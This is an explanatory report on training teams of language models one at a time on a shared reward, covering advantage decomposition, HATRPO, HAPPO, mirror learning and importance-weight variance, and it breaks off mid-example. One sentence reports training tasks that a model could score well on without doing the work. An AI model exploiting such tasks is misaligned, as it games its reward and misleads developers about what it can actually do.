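# Training several language models one at a time on a shared reward, and how the update order matters

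## Background: a team of language models with one reward

A team of language models is a group of models that work on one task, each in its own role, and produce one joint result. One model may write a plan and another the program that carries it out, or one may propose a solution for another to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, can train such a team on a single score for the joint result. Training can update all the models at once, or one at a time so that each update takes account of the earlier ones. For several one-at-a-time schemes, there is a proof that the expected score never falls. These proofs assume conditions that practical training only partly meets, and the outcome of training can depend on which model is updated first.

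### Teams, roles and weights

Each agent in a team is a language model with its own instructions and, in most work on one-at-a-time updating, its own trainable weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) trains a team of four on short Python exercises. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer work in turn, each reading the earlier agents' output, and only the finalizer's program receives a score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair for mathematics, in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Larger teams often have an orchestrator, a model that assigns subtasks to the others. One example in Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration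 Traces*, is Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator can start up to 100 sub-agents.

Whether a team beats one good model depends on the task. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act both as a chief executive and as the specialists it hires, up to eight of them. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the organisation scored 39.0%, against 23.8% for the same model working alone. Organisations did not help on coding benchmarks. When the lone model could write as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the average gain, so much of the benefit came from extra computation. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the calculated running time.

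All nine agents in that organisation run on one set of weights and differ only in their prompts and in what they have read, so any update changes all of them. Updating agents one at a time requires weights that can be trained separately for each agent. The agents can be separate models, or they can share a frozen base model and each have an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares a single shared adapter with one adapter per type of role. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 and froze the sub-agents, because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result and because joint training was unstable.

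### From a score to a better policy

An agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses output a in situation s. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is a message. The model writes the message token by token, so the probability of the message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Likewise, the probability of everything a team writes is the product of the probabilities of its agents' messages.

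A rollout is one recorded run of the team on a task, with its reward R. The same task can give different rollouts with different rewards because the policies are probabilistic. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected reward J(π), the mean of R over the tasks and the rollouts that a team with policy π would produce. If a run has several rewards, J uses their sum, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Most of the language-model teams in this report receive a single reward at the end of a run.

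Training repeats a loop. The team produces a batch of rollouts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs from better-than-usual rollouts become more probable and outputs from worse ones less so. The advantage makes "better than usual" exact:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected reward from situation s onwards if every agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent produces a now and everyone follows their policies afterwards. Suppose that when the coder receives a certain plan, the team's final program passes 60% of the tests on average. A draft from which the team goes on to pass 80% has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The advantage averaged over the agent's own policy is always zero, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over that policy. An agent whose policy doesn't change therefore contributes an expected advantage of zero, and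 the proofs for one-at-a-time updating rely heavily on this fact.

In a team, Q and V also depend on the other agents. For example, a terse plan may have a positive advantage while the coder fills gaps well, but a negative one after training makes the coder more literal. An advantage is specific to one team, so updating any teammate can make it wrong.

### Keeping each step small

Large steps are risky even for a single agent. The advantages come from rollouts of the old policy, and they describe the situations into which the old policy led. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which in situation s is

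KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = Σ_a π_old(a | s) · log( π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If an agent used to choose evenly between two outputs and now picks one of them 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If it picks that output 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. For whole messages, the divergence is a sum over tokens, so a training program can estimate it by comparing the old and new probabilities of the tokens in existing rollouts.

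A trust region is a limit, usually in KL divergence, on how far one update may change a policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman and colleagues, 2015) gave the idea its standard form. It proved that if each update maximises a suitably cautious estimate of the reward, the true expected reward never decreases. The proof uses the largest divergence over all situations, but nobody can check every possible text, so practical versions use weaker limits. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains teams of language models one at a time, held the average divergence to about 0.01 per message. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a closely related scheme, monitored a high quantile of the divergence across situations and undid an update when that quantile exceeded the limit.

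Much language-model training uses a cheaper substitute, proximal policy optimization or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works with the ratio r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s). This ratio is an importance weight: it converts an average over the old policy's outputs into an average over the new policy's outputs, which lets training reuse rollouts from an older policy. PPO maximises the average of

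min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the objective improves as a good output becomes up to 20% more probable, and further increases add nothing. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates a trust region without the heavier computation that the 2015 method requires. The approximation is a loose one. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further, but an update aimed at one output can still drag the probabilities of others well outside the range. Li and colleagues warn that clipping is not equivalent to an exact KL limit and does not in general guarantee that the reward never falls.

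PPO normally estimates V with a second trained network. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without one, and Zhang finds it to be the default in most of the team-training papers surveyed. For each task GRPO samples a group of rollouts and sets the advantage of rollout i to

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. In the plain version, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whichever agent wrote the token.

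A shared reward assigns credit crudely in a team. If a coder rescues a bad plan, the planner's tokens are reinforced as much as the coder's. Li and colleagues point to pairings in which the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, yet a shared reward gives both the same learning signal. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem, which is that agents that speak at different frequencies and in different kinds of rollout have different average rewards, so measuring them all against one group mean can cause sudden spikes in the size of the updates. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 15.2% on a multi-turn search task and by 5.6% on mathematics.

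### Where the shared reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. The reward model then scores the rollouts. Zhang traces a progression from this method to preferences from AI judges, and then to verifiable rewards, where a program compares the result with a known answer. Unit tests, which run code on set inputs and check its outputs, provide a verifiable reward. Deshmukh and colleagues reward their coding team with the fraction of tests that the final program passes.

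Most experiments on one-at-a-time updating use tasks with checkable answers. The training tasks for SAT and TeamTR include planning tasks and mathematics problems with an automatic verifier. Deshmukh and colleagues used unit tests and multiple-choice science questions, and in some runs rewarded the agents for agreeing on the correct choice. The theory behind these schemes comes largely from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which predates current language models and tested its methods on simulated robots and on battles in the computer game StarCraft II. In both, the simulator computes the reward.

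This affects how far the results carry over. A guarantee about J applies only to whatever produces the score, and a reward model adds its own errors. Checkable rewards have problems too. Zarov and colleagues had problems with nearly all the public training environments they used, including incompletely specified tasks and tasks that a model could score well on without doing the work.

### Updating together and updating in turn

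In a simultaneous update, the team produces a batch of rollouts, and the algorithm uses that batch to compute a change for every agent, then applies all the changes at once. Each agent's change is therefore based on how its teammates behaved before their own updates.

One-at-a-time updating trains one agent while the others stay fixed. The next agent's update starts from the changed team. A stage is one pass in which every agent is updated once, and the update order is the order in which the agents take their turns. An intermediate team is the mix of new and old agents partway through a stage. For example, if a planner, a coder and a reviewer are updated in that order, the coder's training has to suit an intermediate team of the new planner, the old coder and the old reviewer.

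The difficult part is finding out how that intermediate team behaves. The trainer can run the team and collect fresh rollouts, which takes more computation, or keep the stale rollouts from before the planner changed and correct for the difference with importance weights or some other adjustment. Much of the difference between the published schemes comes from this choice.

The update order is different from the speaking order, which is the order in which agents produce their outputs when the team works on a task. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish them as "update order" and "execution order". The speaking order is part of the task's design and determines what each agent can read. For example, the coder sees the plan, but the planner never sees the code. The update order exists only during training. Three agents with one fixed speaking order can be updated in six different orders, and a trainer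 could begin with the reviewer even though the reviewer speaks last.

The order in which the agents act interacts with the order in which they are updated. Updating the planner changes the plans that the coder reads. Updating the coder leaves the planner's input unchanged but changes the result of each plan, which alters the planner's advantages. The literature uses "sequential" for both orders. The agents in *COSAC*'s sequential teams act one after another, while the sequential updates of Kuba and colleagues train agents one at a time even though they all act simultaneously.

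### A two-agent example

A small example shows what can go wrong when agents update together. Two agents each write half of a program at the same time, without seeing the other's half. A distance needs to be converted from miles to kilometres in one half or the other. Each agent chooses 0 (leave the distance alone) or 1 (convert it), and the shared reward is the number of tests passed out of ten.

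| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 6 | 0 |

If neither agent converts, half the tests pass. One conversion helps, and it helps more in the second half of the program. Two conversions ruin every result. Write R(0,1) for the reward when agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, so that R(0,1) = 9 and R(1,0) = 6. Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses 1, and q the probability that agent 2 does. Weighting the four rewards by their probabilities gives

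J = 5(1 − p)(1 − q) + 6p(1 − q) + 9(1 − p)q + 0·pq = 5 + p + 4q − 10pq

When p = q = 0, the reward is 5. If only agent 1 switches to 1, the reward rises by 1. If only agent 2 switches, it rises by 4. If both switch, the reward falls to 0, not the 10 that adding the two gains would predict.

The term −10pq causes the collapse. With q fixed, moving agent 1 from 0 to 1 changes the reward by 1 − 10q, which is positive only when q is below 0.1. For agent 2 the change is 4 − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 0.4. Each agent therefore has no reason to switch once the other has switched. Updating one agent at a time avoids the collapse because the second agent is updated after the first has switched, when another switch would reduce the reward to 0. The team stops at a reward of 6 if agent 1 moves first and 9 if agent 2 does.

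The full switch is an extreme case, chosen for its easy arithmetic. Suppose instead that both agents raise their probability of choosing 1 from 0 to the same value t. Then J = 5 + 5t − 10t², which rises from 5 to 5.625 at t = 0.25, returns to 5 at t = 0.5, and falls below 5 after that. Small simultaneous steps can therefore help. A trust region would rule out the full switch, because the KL divergence from a policy that always chooses 0 to one that never does is infinite.

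Giving each agent a trust region does not remove the problem, however. Kuba and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with unit variance, and the shared reward is the product. The means start at −0.25 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each agent has a KL limit of 0.5, which for these curves lets it shift its mean by at most 1. If each agent treats the other as fixed, agent 1 does best to raise its mean to 0.75 and agent 2 does best to lower its mean to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to about 0.19, but making both at once lowers it to about −0.56, even though both agents stay within their limits. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 responds to the new mean of 0.75, agent 2 raises its own mean to 1.25, and the expected reward reaches about 0.94.

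## Why updating one agent at a time can guarantee improvement

Updating the agents in turn avoided the collapse in the two-agent example because the second agent's update was based only on the gain that remained after the first agent had been updated. Kuba and colleagues used this idea to prove that the expected reward never falls from one stage to the next. Their proof combines an exact way of splitting the team's advantage among its agents with a bound on the error from evaluating a new team on the old team's rollouts.

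### Splitting the advantage among the agents

Suppose that n agents act at the same moment in situation s. The joint advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) compares their joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) with what the current team achieves on average. To split it, put the agents in any order and number them 1 to n in that order. Let Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) be the expected reward when the first m agents take these actions and the remaining agents draw theirs from their current policies. Then Q_0 is V(s), because no action is fixed yet, and Q_n is Q(s, a). The conditional advantage of agent m is the step from one of these values to the next:

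A_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) = Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) − Q_{m−1}(s, a_1, …, a_{m−1})

It measures how much better a_m is than agent m's average choice, given what the agents before it in the order have done. When the steps are added up, every value between Q_0 and Q_n appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves Q_n − Q_0. Therefore

A(s, a) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n)

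This identity is the multi-agent advantage decomposition. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) point out that it holds in any cooperative task in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same line of work. The decomposition does not require the assumption, which some other methods for training teams must make, that the team's value splits into separate contributions from the agents.

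In the two-agent example, both agents start by always choosing 0, so V = 5. If both switch to 1, the reward is 0 and the joint advantage is −5. The two orders split it differently:

| Order | First agent's term | Second agent's term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 6 − 5 = +1 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −5 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | 9 − 5 = +4 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −5 |

The gains of +1 and +4 assume that the other agent does not change. The decomposition corrects for this by assigning the whole loss from the clash to whichever agent comes second. An agent's term is therefore not a fair measure of its contribution, since the same switch by agent 1 counts as +1 in one order and −9 in the other. Lin and Lee (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Q-weighted Policy Optimization*, compare the terms to the marginal contributions behind the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages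 each player's contribution over all orders. Here the averages would be −4 for agent 1 and −1 for agent 2.

Like an ordinary advantage, A_m averages to zero over agent m's own current policy, because Q_{m−1} is the average of Q_m over that policy. An agent that keeps its current policy therefore contributes zero, however the earlier agents have changed theirs.

### A lower bound on the new reward

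Let π be the team before a stage and π̄ the team after it. An identity from single-agent reinforcement learning, which Lin and Lee prove for teams, connects the two rewards:

J(π̄) − J(π) = Σ_s ρ_π̄(s) · E[ A(s, a) ], with a drawn from π̄

Here ρ_π̄(s) is the new team's expected number of visits to situation s, with later visits discounted by γ, and A is the old team's advantage. The reward rises if the new team's actions have a positive advantage A on average across the situations the new team reaches.

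The two-agent example has a single step and a single situation, so updates cannot change which situations the agents visit. The identity and the decomposition then imply that the change in reward exactly equals the sum of the agents' expected conditional advantages, and the size of the updates does not need a limit. If agent 1 goes first, its term is p, which is largest at p = 1. Agent 2's term is then −6q, which is largest at q = 0, so the team stops at a reward of 6, as before.

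A longer task is harder because ρ_π̄ depends on the new policies, and nobody knows it before the new team has run. The proof replaces it with ρ_π, which the existing rollouts can estimate. Write L_m for agent m's expected conditional advantage summed over the old team's visits, with the actions of agents 1 to m drawn from their new policies. The single-agent trust-region proof of 2015 bounds the error of this replacement by a constant times the largest KL divergence in any situation. If the agents act independently given s, the team's divergence is the sum of the agents' divergences, so the bound also splits by agent:

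J(π̄) ≥ J(π) + Σ_m [ L_m − C · KL_max(π_m, π̄_m) ], where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is an agent's divergence in the situation where its policy changes most, and max|A| is the largest joint advantage in absolute value.

In the ideal procedure, the algorithm draws an order and updates the agents one at a time. For each agent, it picks the policy that maximises that agent's bracket, given the new policies of the agents before it. Keeping the old policy is always an option, and it makes the bracket zero because both L_m and the divergence are zero. The maximum of each bracket is therefore at least zero, so the sum is also at least zero and J(π̄) ≥ J(π). This holds for any order the algorithm draws.

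The guarantee is useful only if some change to an agent's policy makes its bracket positive. If the policy gives every action some probability, a small enough step in a helpful direction does this, because a small step of size t changes L_m in proportion to t but the divergence only in proportion to t². But the steps may have to be very small. For the first agent, L_1 cannot exceed max|A| / (1 − γ), so its bracket can be positive only if KL_max is below (1 − γ) / (4γ). With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025. An agent that used to choose evenly between two outputs could then raise the probability of one of them to at most about 53.5%.

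The bound also holds for intermediate teams, in which the later agents still have their old policies and contribute zero. Every intermediate team is therefore at least as good as the team at the start of the stage, but it may be worse than the one just before it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, make this criticism of HAPPO, one of the two algorithms that Kuba and colleagues derived from the proof. A later agent's update may cancel part of what the earlier agents gained, because it relies on advantages of the original team. In their analysis of a simple sequential scheme, the possible error includes a term that grows with how far the earlier agents have moved, and the current agent cannot shrink that term by taking a smaller step. They find similar terms for HAPPO. Collecting fresh rollouts before every update avoids the problem, but a team of n agents then needs n batches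 per stage.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

Nobody can carry out the ideal procedure for a large task, since it requires the advantage of every joint action in every situation. Kuba and colleagues derived two practical algorithms from it. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) limits each step through the KL divergence, and HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) uses clipping in the style of PPO. "Heterogeneous" means that each agent has its own policy and may have its own kind of actions. Both algorithms run through the same stage:

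1. The current team produces a batch of rollouts. The algorithm estimates the joint advantage of every joint action in the batch, with the help of a value network that it trains alongside the agents.
2. It draws a random order of the agents and gives each joint action in the batch a score M, which at first is just the estimated joint advantage.
3. It updates the first agent so that actions with high scores become more probable, within the limit on the step.
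4. For each joint action, it computes the ratio of the updated agent's new probability to its old one, and multiplies M by that ratio.
5. It updates the next agent on the new scores, reweights again, and continues until every agent has had its turn. The new team then collects the next batch.

The reweighting in step 4 adjusts a later agent's update for the earlier ones. The batch contains actions from the teammates' old policies, and the importance weights make it count as though their new policies had produced it. All the agents can therefore use the same estimate of the joint advantage, and the algorithm does not need a separate value network for each.

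The two-agent example shows the effect if both agents start by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward is again 5. Agent 1 does better with 0, so suppose its update lowers its probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.3. Its weights are then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a 0 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a 1.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2's choice | Joint advantage | Weight | New score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
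| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +4 | 1.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.6 | −3.0 |

Before the reweighting, agent 2's choice of 1 had an average score of −0.5 and its choice of 0 had +0.5, so an update would have made 1 less probable. After the reweighting, the averages are +1.3 and +0.3, so the update makes 1 more probable. Agent 1's update alone raises the expected reward from 5 to 5.8. If agent 2 then raises its probability of choosing 1 to 0.7, the expected reward rises to 6.0. If it had used the old scores and lowered the probability to 0.3, the expected reward would have fallen to 5.6.

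HATRPO replaces the penalty on the largest divergence with a limit δ on the average divergence over the situations in the batch. It approximates the objective by a straight line and the divergence by a quadratic, which gives a formula for the new weights θ of the agent's network:

θ_new = θ_old + α · √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g

The vector g is the gradient of the objective, the direction in weight space that raises the objective fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence, and multiplying by its inverse favours weight changes that alter the policy little. The square root scales the step so that the approximate divergence just reaches δ. The factor α, which is below 1, shortens the step, and a search finds a suitable value for it.

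HAPPO takes several ordinary gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with M in place of the advantage, so it doesn't need the matrix H. The clip applies only to the current agent's probability ratio, not to the earlier agents' ratios in M. M contains one ratio for each agent already updated, so the scores become noisier as the stage goes on.

### Assumptions that the practical algorithms drop

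| | The proof | HATRPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages | exact for every situation and joint action | estimates from one batch | estimates from one batch |
| Limit on a step | penalty on the largest divergence in any situation | limit on the average divergence | clipped probability ratio |
| Maximisation | exact, over all possible policies | one approximate step | several gradient steps |
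| Agents' view | the full situation | usually only part of it | usually only part of it |

The first row weakens the argument most. The proof requires the true bracket to be at least zero, but a practical algorithm maximises an estimate of it. If an error in the estimate makes a harmful change look helpful, the algorithm makes the change and the reward can fall. Maximisation makes this more likely because it favours policies whose estimates are too high. Limiting the average divergence is a weaker safeguard than limiting the largest one, because a policy can change a lot in a rare situation without affecting the average much. The new team may then reach that situation more often than the old one did.

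Zhong and colleagues assume in their theory that every agent sees the full situation. They do this to keep the problem tractable, because finding the best policies for agents that each see only part of the situation can take more than exponential time in the worst case. In their experiments on simulated robots and computer games, the agents act on partial observations, in some cases with a recurrent network that remembers earlier ones. The agents did well in these tests, but the proof does not account for these results.

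Teams of language models depart further from the theory. The agents read different texts, and a coder that has read the plan does not act independently of the planner. A trainer can restore independence by treating each message as a separate step in which only one agent acts. Then only one agent's conditional advantage can differ from zero in each situation, so there is no joint advantage to divide among the agents. A change in the planner affects the coder only through the plans it receives. Any conflict between their updates therefore comes from a change in the situations visited, which only the penalty covers. This makes limits on update size much more important for agents that take turns than for agents that act simultaneously.

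The proof also depends on separate weights, since each bracket is at least zero only because the algorithm can leave that agent unchanged. Zhong and colleagues give a game in which even the best shared policy does badly. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half choose the other. Separate policies can get the reward every time, but a single policy that cannot tell the agents apart succeeds with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/8 for four agents and 1/128 for eight. The game overstates the problem for language models, because their prompts tell them which role they have.

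### Convergence to a Nash equilibrium

A reward that never falls could still stop rising too early, so Kuba and colleagues prove a second theorem about the ideal procedure. If every possible update order has a fixed positive probability of being drawn at each stage, the sequence of team policies has at least one limit point, and every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. A limit point is a team policy that the sequence keeps returning to, ever more closely. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

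The first theorem shows that the reward never falls. The reward also has an upper limit, so it must settle at some value. Suppose that at a limit point some agent could still raise the reward alone. Whenever the team came close to that point and the draw put this agent first, its update would raise the reward by at least some fixed amount. Random draws would put the agent first again and again, so the reward would keep growing, which contradicts the fact that it settles.

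An equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. In the two-agent example, the outcomes with rewards of 9 and 6 are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, agent 1 converts with probability 0.4 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. The expected reward is then 5.4, and neither agent can change it by changing only its own policy.

A team with a reward of 6 can reach 9 only if both agents change. If they change one at a time, the reward has to fall before it rises, and the improvement guarantee rules that out. The guarantee therefore prevents a collapse in reward, but it can also keep the team at a poor result. The theorem does not limit how poor that result can be relative to the best one. If the best reward were 900 instead of 9, the team would be just as stuck at 6.

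In other games, updating in turn reaches the best result whichever agent goes first. Zhong and colleagues use a two-agent game in which the team earns 2 if exactly one agent chooses 1, nothing if neither does, and −1 if both do. If each agent starts by choosing 1 with a probability below 0.4, and each in turn switches to its best response, the team earns 2 in either order.

### Mirror learning

HAPPO's link to the original proof is weak because clipping doesn't enforce a trust region. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a different proof that covers a family of algorithms.

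In this family, the agents update in a random order, and each maximises its expected conditional advantage minus a "drift", which is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The drift must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero at the old policy. An algorithm may also restrict the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy, as long as it allows some movement in every direction.

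The new proof has no constant C. It applies when each agent's new policy scores at least zero in every situation, which an agent can always achieve by keeping its old policy. Because the drift is never negative, each agent's expected conditional advantage is also at least zero, and so is their sum. The change in the team's reward is a weighted sum of these totals over the situations that the new team visits. The weights cannot be negative, so the reward cannot fall, however much the new team's visits differ from the old team's.

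The guarantee requires that no situation gets worse. An exact maximiser that can set the policy separately in each situation meets this condition, because it could restore the old policy wherever the new one scored below zero. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that helps on average can do harm in some of them, and the updated team may encounter those more often.

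HAPPO fits the template exactly. Its clipped objective equals the expected conditional advantage minus a drift, which is the average amount that clipping removes. With ε = 0.2, for example, an action with an advantage of +1 whose probability has grown by half contributes 1.2 instead of 1.5, so it adds 0.3 to the drift. For small changes, clipping removes nothing, so the drift and its slope are zero, as required. HATRPO also fits, with no drift and a neighbourhood defined by the average divergence. Kuba, Feng and colleagues conclude that both algorithms are instances of a sound method, whereas earlier work had presented them as approximations to one. This is correct when the advantages and the maximisation are exact, but in practice the algorithms take a few gradient steps on estimates.

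The same theorem covers HAA2C, which has no drift and no limit on its steps, so the guarantee doesn't require a trust region when the advantages are exact. In Lin and Lee's tests on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by two agents, HAA2C scored 1,124 on average, HATRPO 3,744 and HAPPO 5,523, which suggests that a trust region matters a good deal when the advantages are estimated.

### HAQO and learned value estimates

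Lin and Lee's algorithm, HAQO, extends sequential updating to diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A diffusion policy can represent several different strategies at once, but computing the probability of a particular action is impractical, so HAQO cannot use the usual importance weights. Instead, it trains each agent to reproduce sampled actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage given the policies of the agents already updated. It also trains on some uniformly random actions, which keeps the policy from collapsing onto one strategy.

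The guarantee rests on five conditions. Rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1, and small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the policy. Every estimated value of Q lies within a fixed error ε_Q of the true value. Each agent's update stays within a trust region of radius δ_i. For the sequential updates alone, the bound is

J(π̄) − J(π) ≥ Σ_i [ L_i(new) − L_i(old) ] − Σ_i C_i · δ_i²

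where each C_i is of order γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The theorem for the full algorithm subtracts a further amount proportional to ε_Q. It is a more modest promise than the original one, since the reward can fall whenever the gains are smaller than these deductions. It is also closer to practice, because it admits that the value estimates are wrong and states what the error costs.

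Two details of the trust-region condition are doubtful. Lin and Lee define δ_i as a limit on the average KL divergence, but the penalty in Kuba and colleagues' bound depends on the divergence itself, not its square. A squared term would make sense if δ_i limited the change in probabilities directly. Lin and Lee also allow clipping as an alternative, provided the probability ratios stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, but clipping does not ensure that they do.

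HAQO had the highest average score on five of six simulated robot tasks, and HAPPO led on the sixth. Each method was trained three times, and four of HAQO's five leads were smaller than its standard deviation. When Lin and Lee updated the agents simultaneously on a task for two robot hands, the agents learned more slowly and the hands often dropped objects. The type of policy also had a large effect. In a football exercise with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, agents with diffusion policies scored 97.3 on average, compared with 66.8 for agents with Gaussian policies.

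## Reusing one batch after earlier agents have changed

HAPPO collects one batch of rollouts per stage and uses it for every agent, so only the first agent in the update order trains on data from the current team. By the fourth agent's turn, three of its teammates have new policies, but the batch was collected with their old ones.

Stale rollouts differ from what the updated team would produce in three ways. The earlier agents would now choose some of the recorded actions more or less often. The advantages were estimated as if the old team would finish each run. The new team may also reach situations that the old team did not. HAPPO's importance weight corrects the mix of actions. A2PO (agent-by-agent policy optimisation), which Wang and colleagues propose, also adjusts the advantages. Both algorithms still train on the situations the old team reached.

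### Deriving HAPPO's weight

Number the agents in update order, and suppose that agents 1 to m − 1 already have new policies π̄. Agent m's update should raise the expected value of A_m = Q_m − Q_{m−1}, with the earlier agents acting on their new policies. The batch only contains joint actions from the old policies π. For one situation s, define

r_j = π̄_j(a_j | s) / π_j(a_j | s) and W = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_{m−1}

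Q_m already averages over the old policies of the agents after m. Averaging it over the new policies of agents 1 to m therefore gives a sum over joint actions, in which each Q(s, a) has the new probabilities of the first m agents and the old probabilities of the rest. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old team's probability of the joint action turns the sum into an average over the old team of W · r_m · Q(s, a). The same step turns the expected value of Q_{m−1} into an average of W · Q(s, a). Both W · r_m and W average 1, so subtracting V(s) from Q changes nothing in the difference:

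E[A_m] = E_old[ (r_m − 1) · W · A(s, a) ]

Only r_m depends on agent m's new policy, so the −1 adds a constant that the update can ignore. This leaves r_m · M, where M = W · A(s, a) is the score that HAPPO passes from agent to agent. Kuba and colleagues prove that the identity is exact in each situation, however much the earlier agents have changed, provided the old policies gave every action a nonzero probability.

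### How the variance compounds

Each ratio r_j has a mean of 1 under the old policy, but its mean square exceeds 1 as soon as the policy changes. If the agents act independently in s, the mean square of W is the product of the mean squares of the individual ratios. With a mean square of 1.5 per agent, the product is 3.4 after three agents and about 38 after nine. After nine agents, W has a standard deviation of about 6 around its mean of 1. A common rule of thumb divides the number of rollouts by the mean square of the weights, so 1,000 rollouts would be equivalent to about 26 unweighted ones.

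Deshmukh and colleagues find the same product in the variance of HA-GRPO, their version of GRPO with HAPPO-style weights. For N rollouts and a largest reward of R_max, the variance is on the order of R_max² / N times the product of the earlier agents' mean squares. In their tests with simple simulated agents, HA-GRPO's errors were larger for agents later in the order.

The product grows faster when the steps are larger. An agent that used to choose evenly between two outputs reaches a mean square of 1.5 only if it now picks one of them 85% of the time. At 60%, the mean square is 1.04, and nine such agents give a product of 1.4. Small steps therefore largely solve the problem for agents that each make one simple choice.

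Xie and colleagues write the ratio for a message as the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the variance also compounds within a single agent's output. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely words, and an update shifts every choice to 52:48. The mean squared ratio is 1.0016 for one token, 1.9 for a 400-token message, 6.8 for three agents' messages of that length, and more than 300 for nine. Many tokens in real messages are almost certain and add little, but the variance still compounds. Clipping each token's ratio at 1 ± 0.2 would not prevent this growth, because the token ratios here are only 1.04 and 0.96.

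Teams that take turns need a different weight, because HAPPO's weight covers actions taken at the same moment. If each message is a separate step, no teammate acts during that step, and the weight is always 1. HA-GRPO instead weights a rollout by the ratios of the new to old probabilities of the upstream agents' complete messages. This makes the old planner's plans count in proportion to how often the new planner would write them, but it also brings the full variance of those message ratios into the coder's training.

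### What capping the weights costs

Suppose the old planner wrote a certain kind of plan 2% of the time and the new one writes it 30% of the time. These plans have a weight of 15, and all other plans have a weight of about 0.71. A batch of 16 rollouts from the old planner has a 72% chance of containing none of these plans. If it contains exactly one, that rollout outweighs the other fifteen together.

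Deshmukh and colleagues limit the damage by capping HA-GRPO's weights at 5 in their tests with simulated agents. In the planner example, that cap would reduce the plan's share of the total weight from 30% to 12.5%, so the coder would be trained for a planner between the old one and the new one. More rollouts reduce the noise of uncapped weights, but they do not remove the bias the cap causes.

### How a later update can undo an earlier one

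Even exact weights like HAPPO's leave a problem in tasks with several steps. Suppose a drafter writes a short or a long draft with equal probability, then an editor revises it. A short draft always earns 6.1. A long draft earns 8 if the editor restructures it and 4 if the editor only polishes it. The editor does each half the time, so a long draft earns 6.0 on average and the team's expected reward is 6.05.

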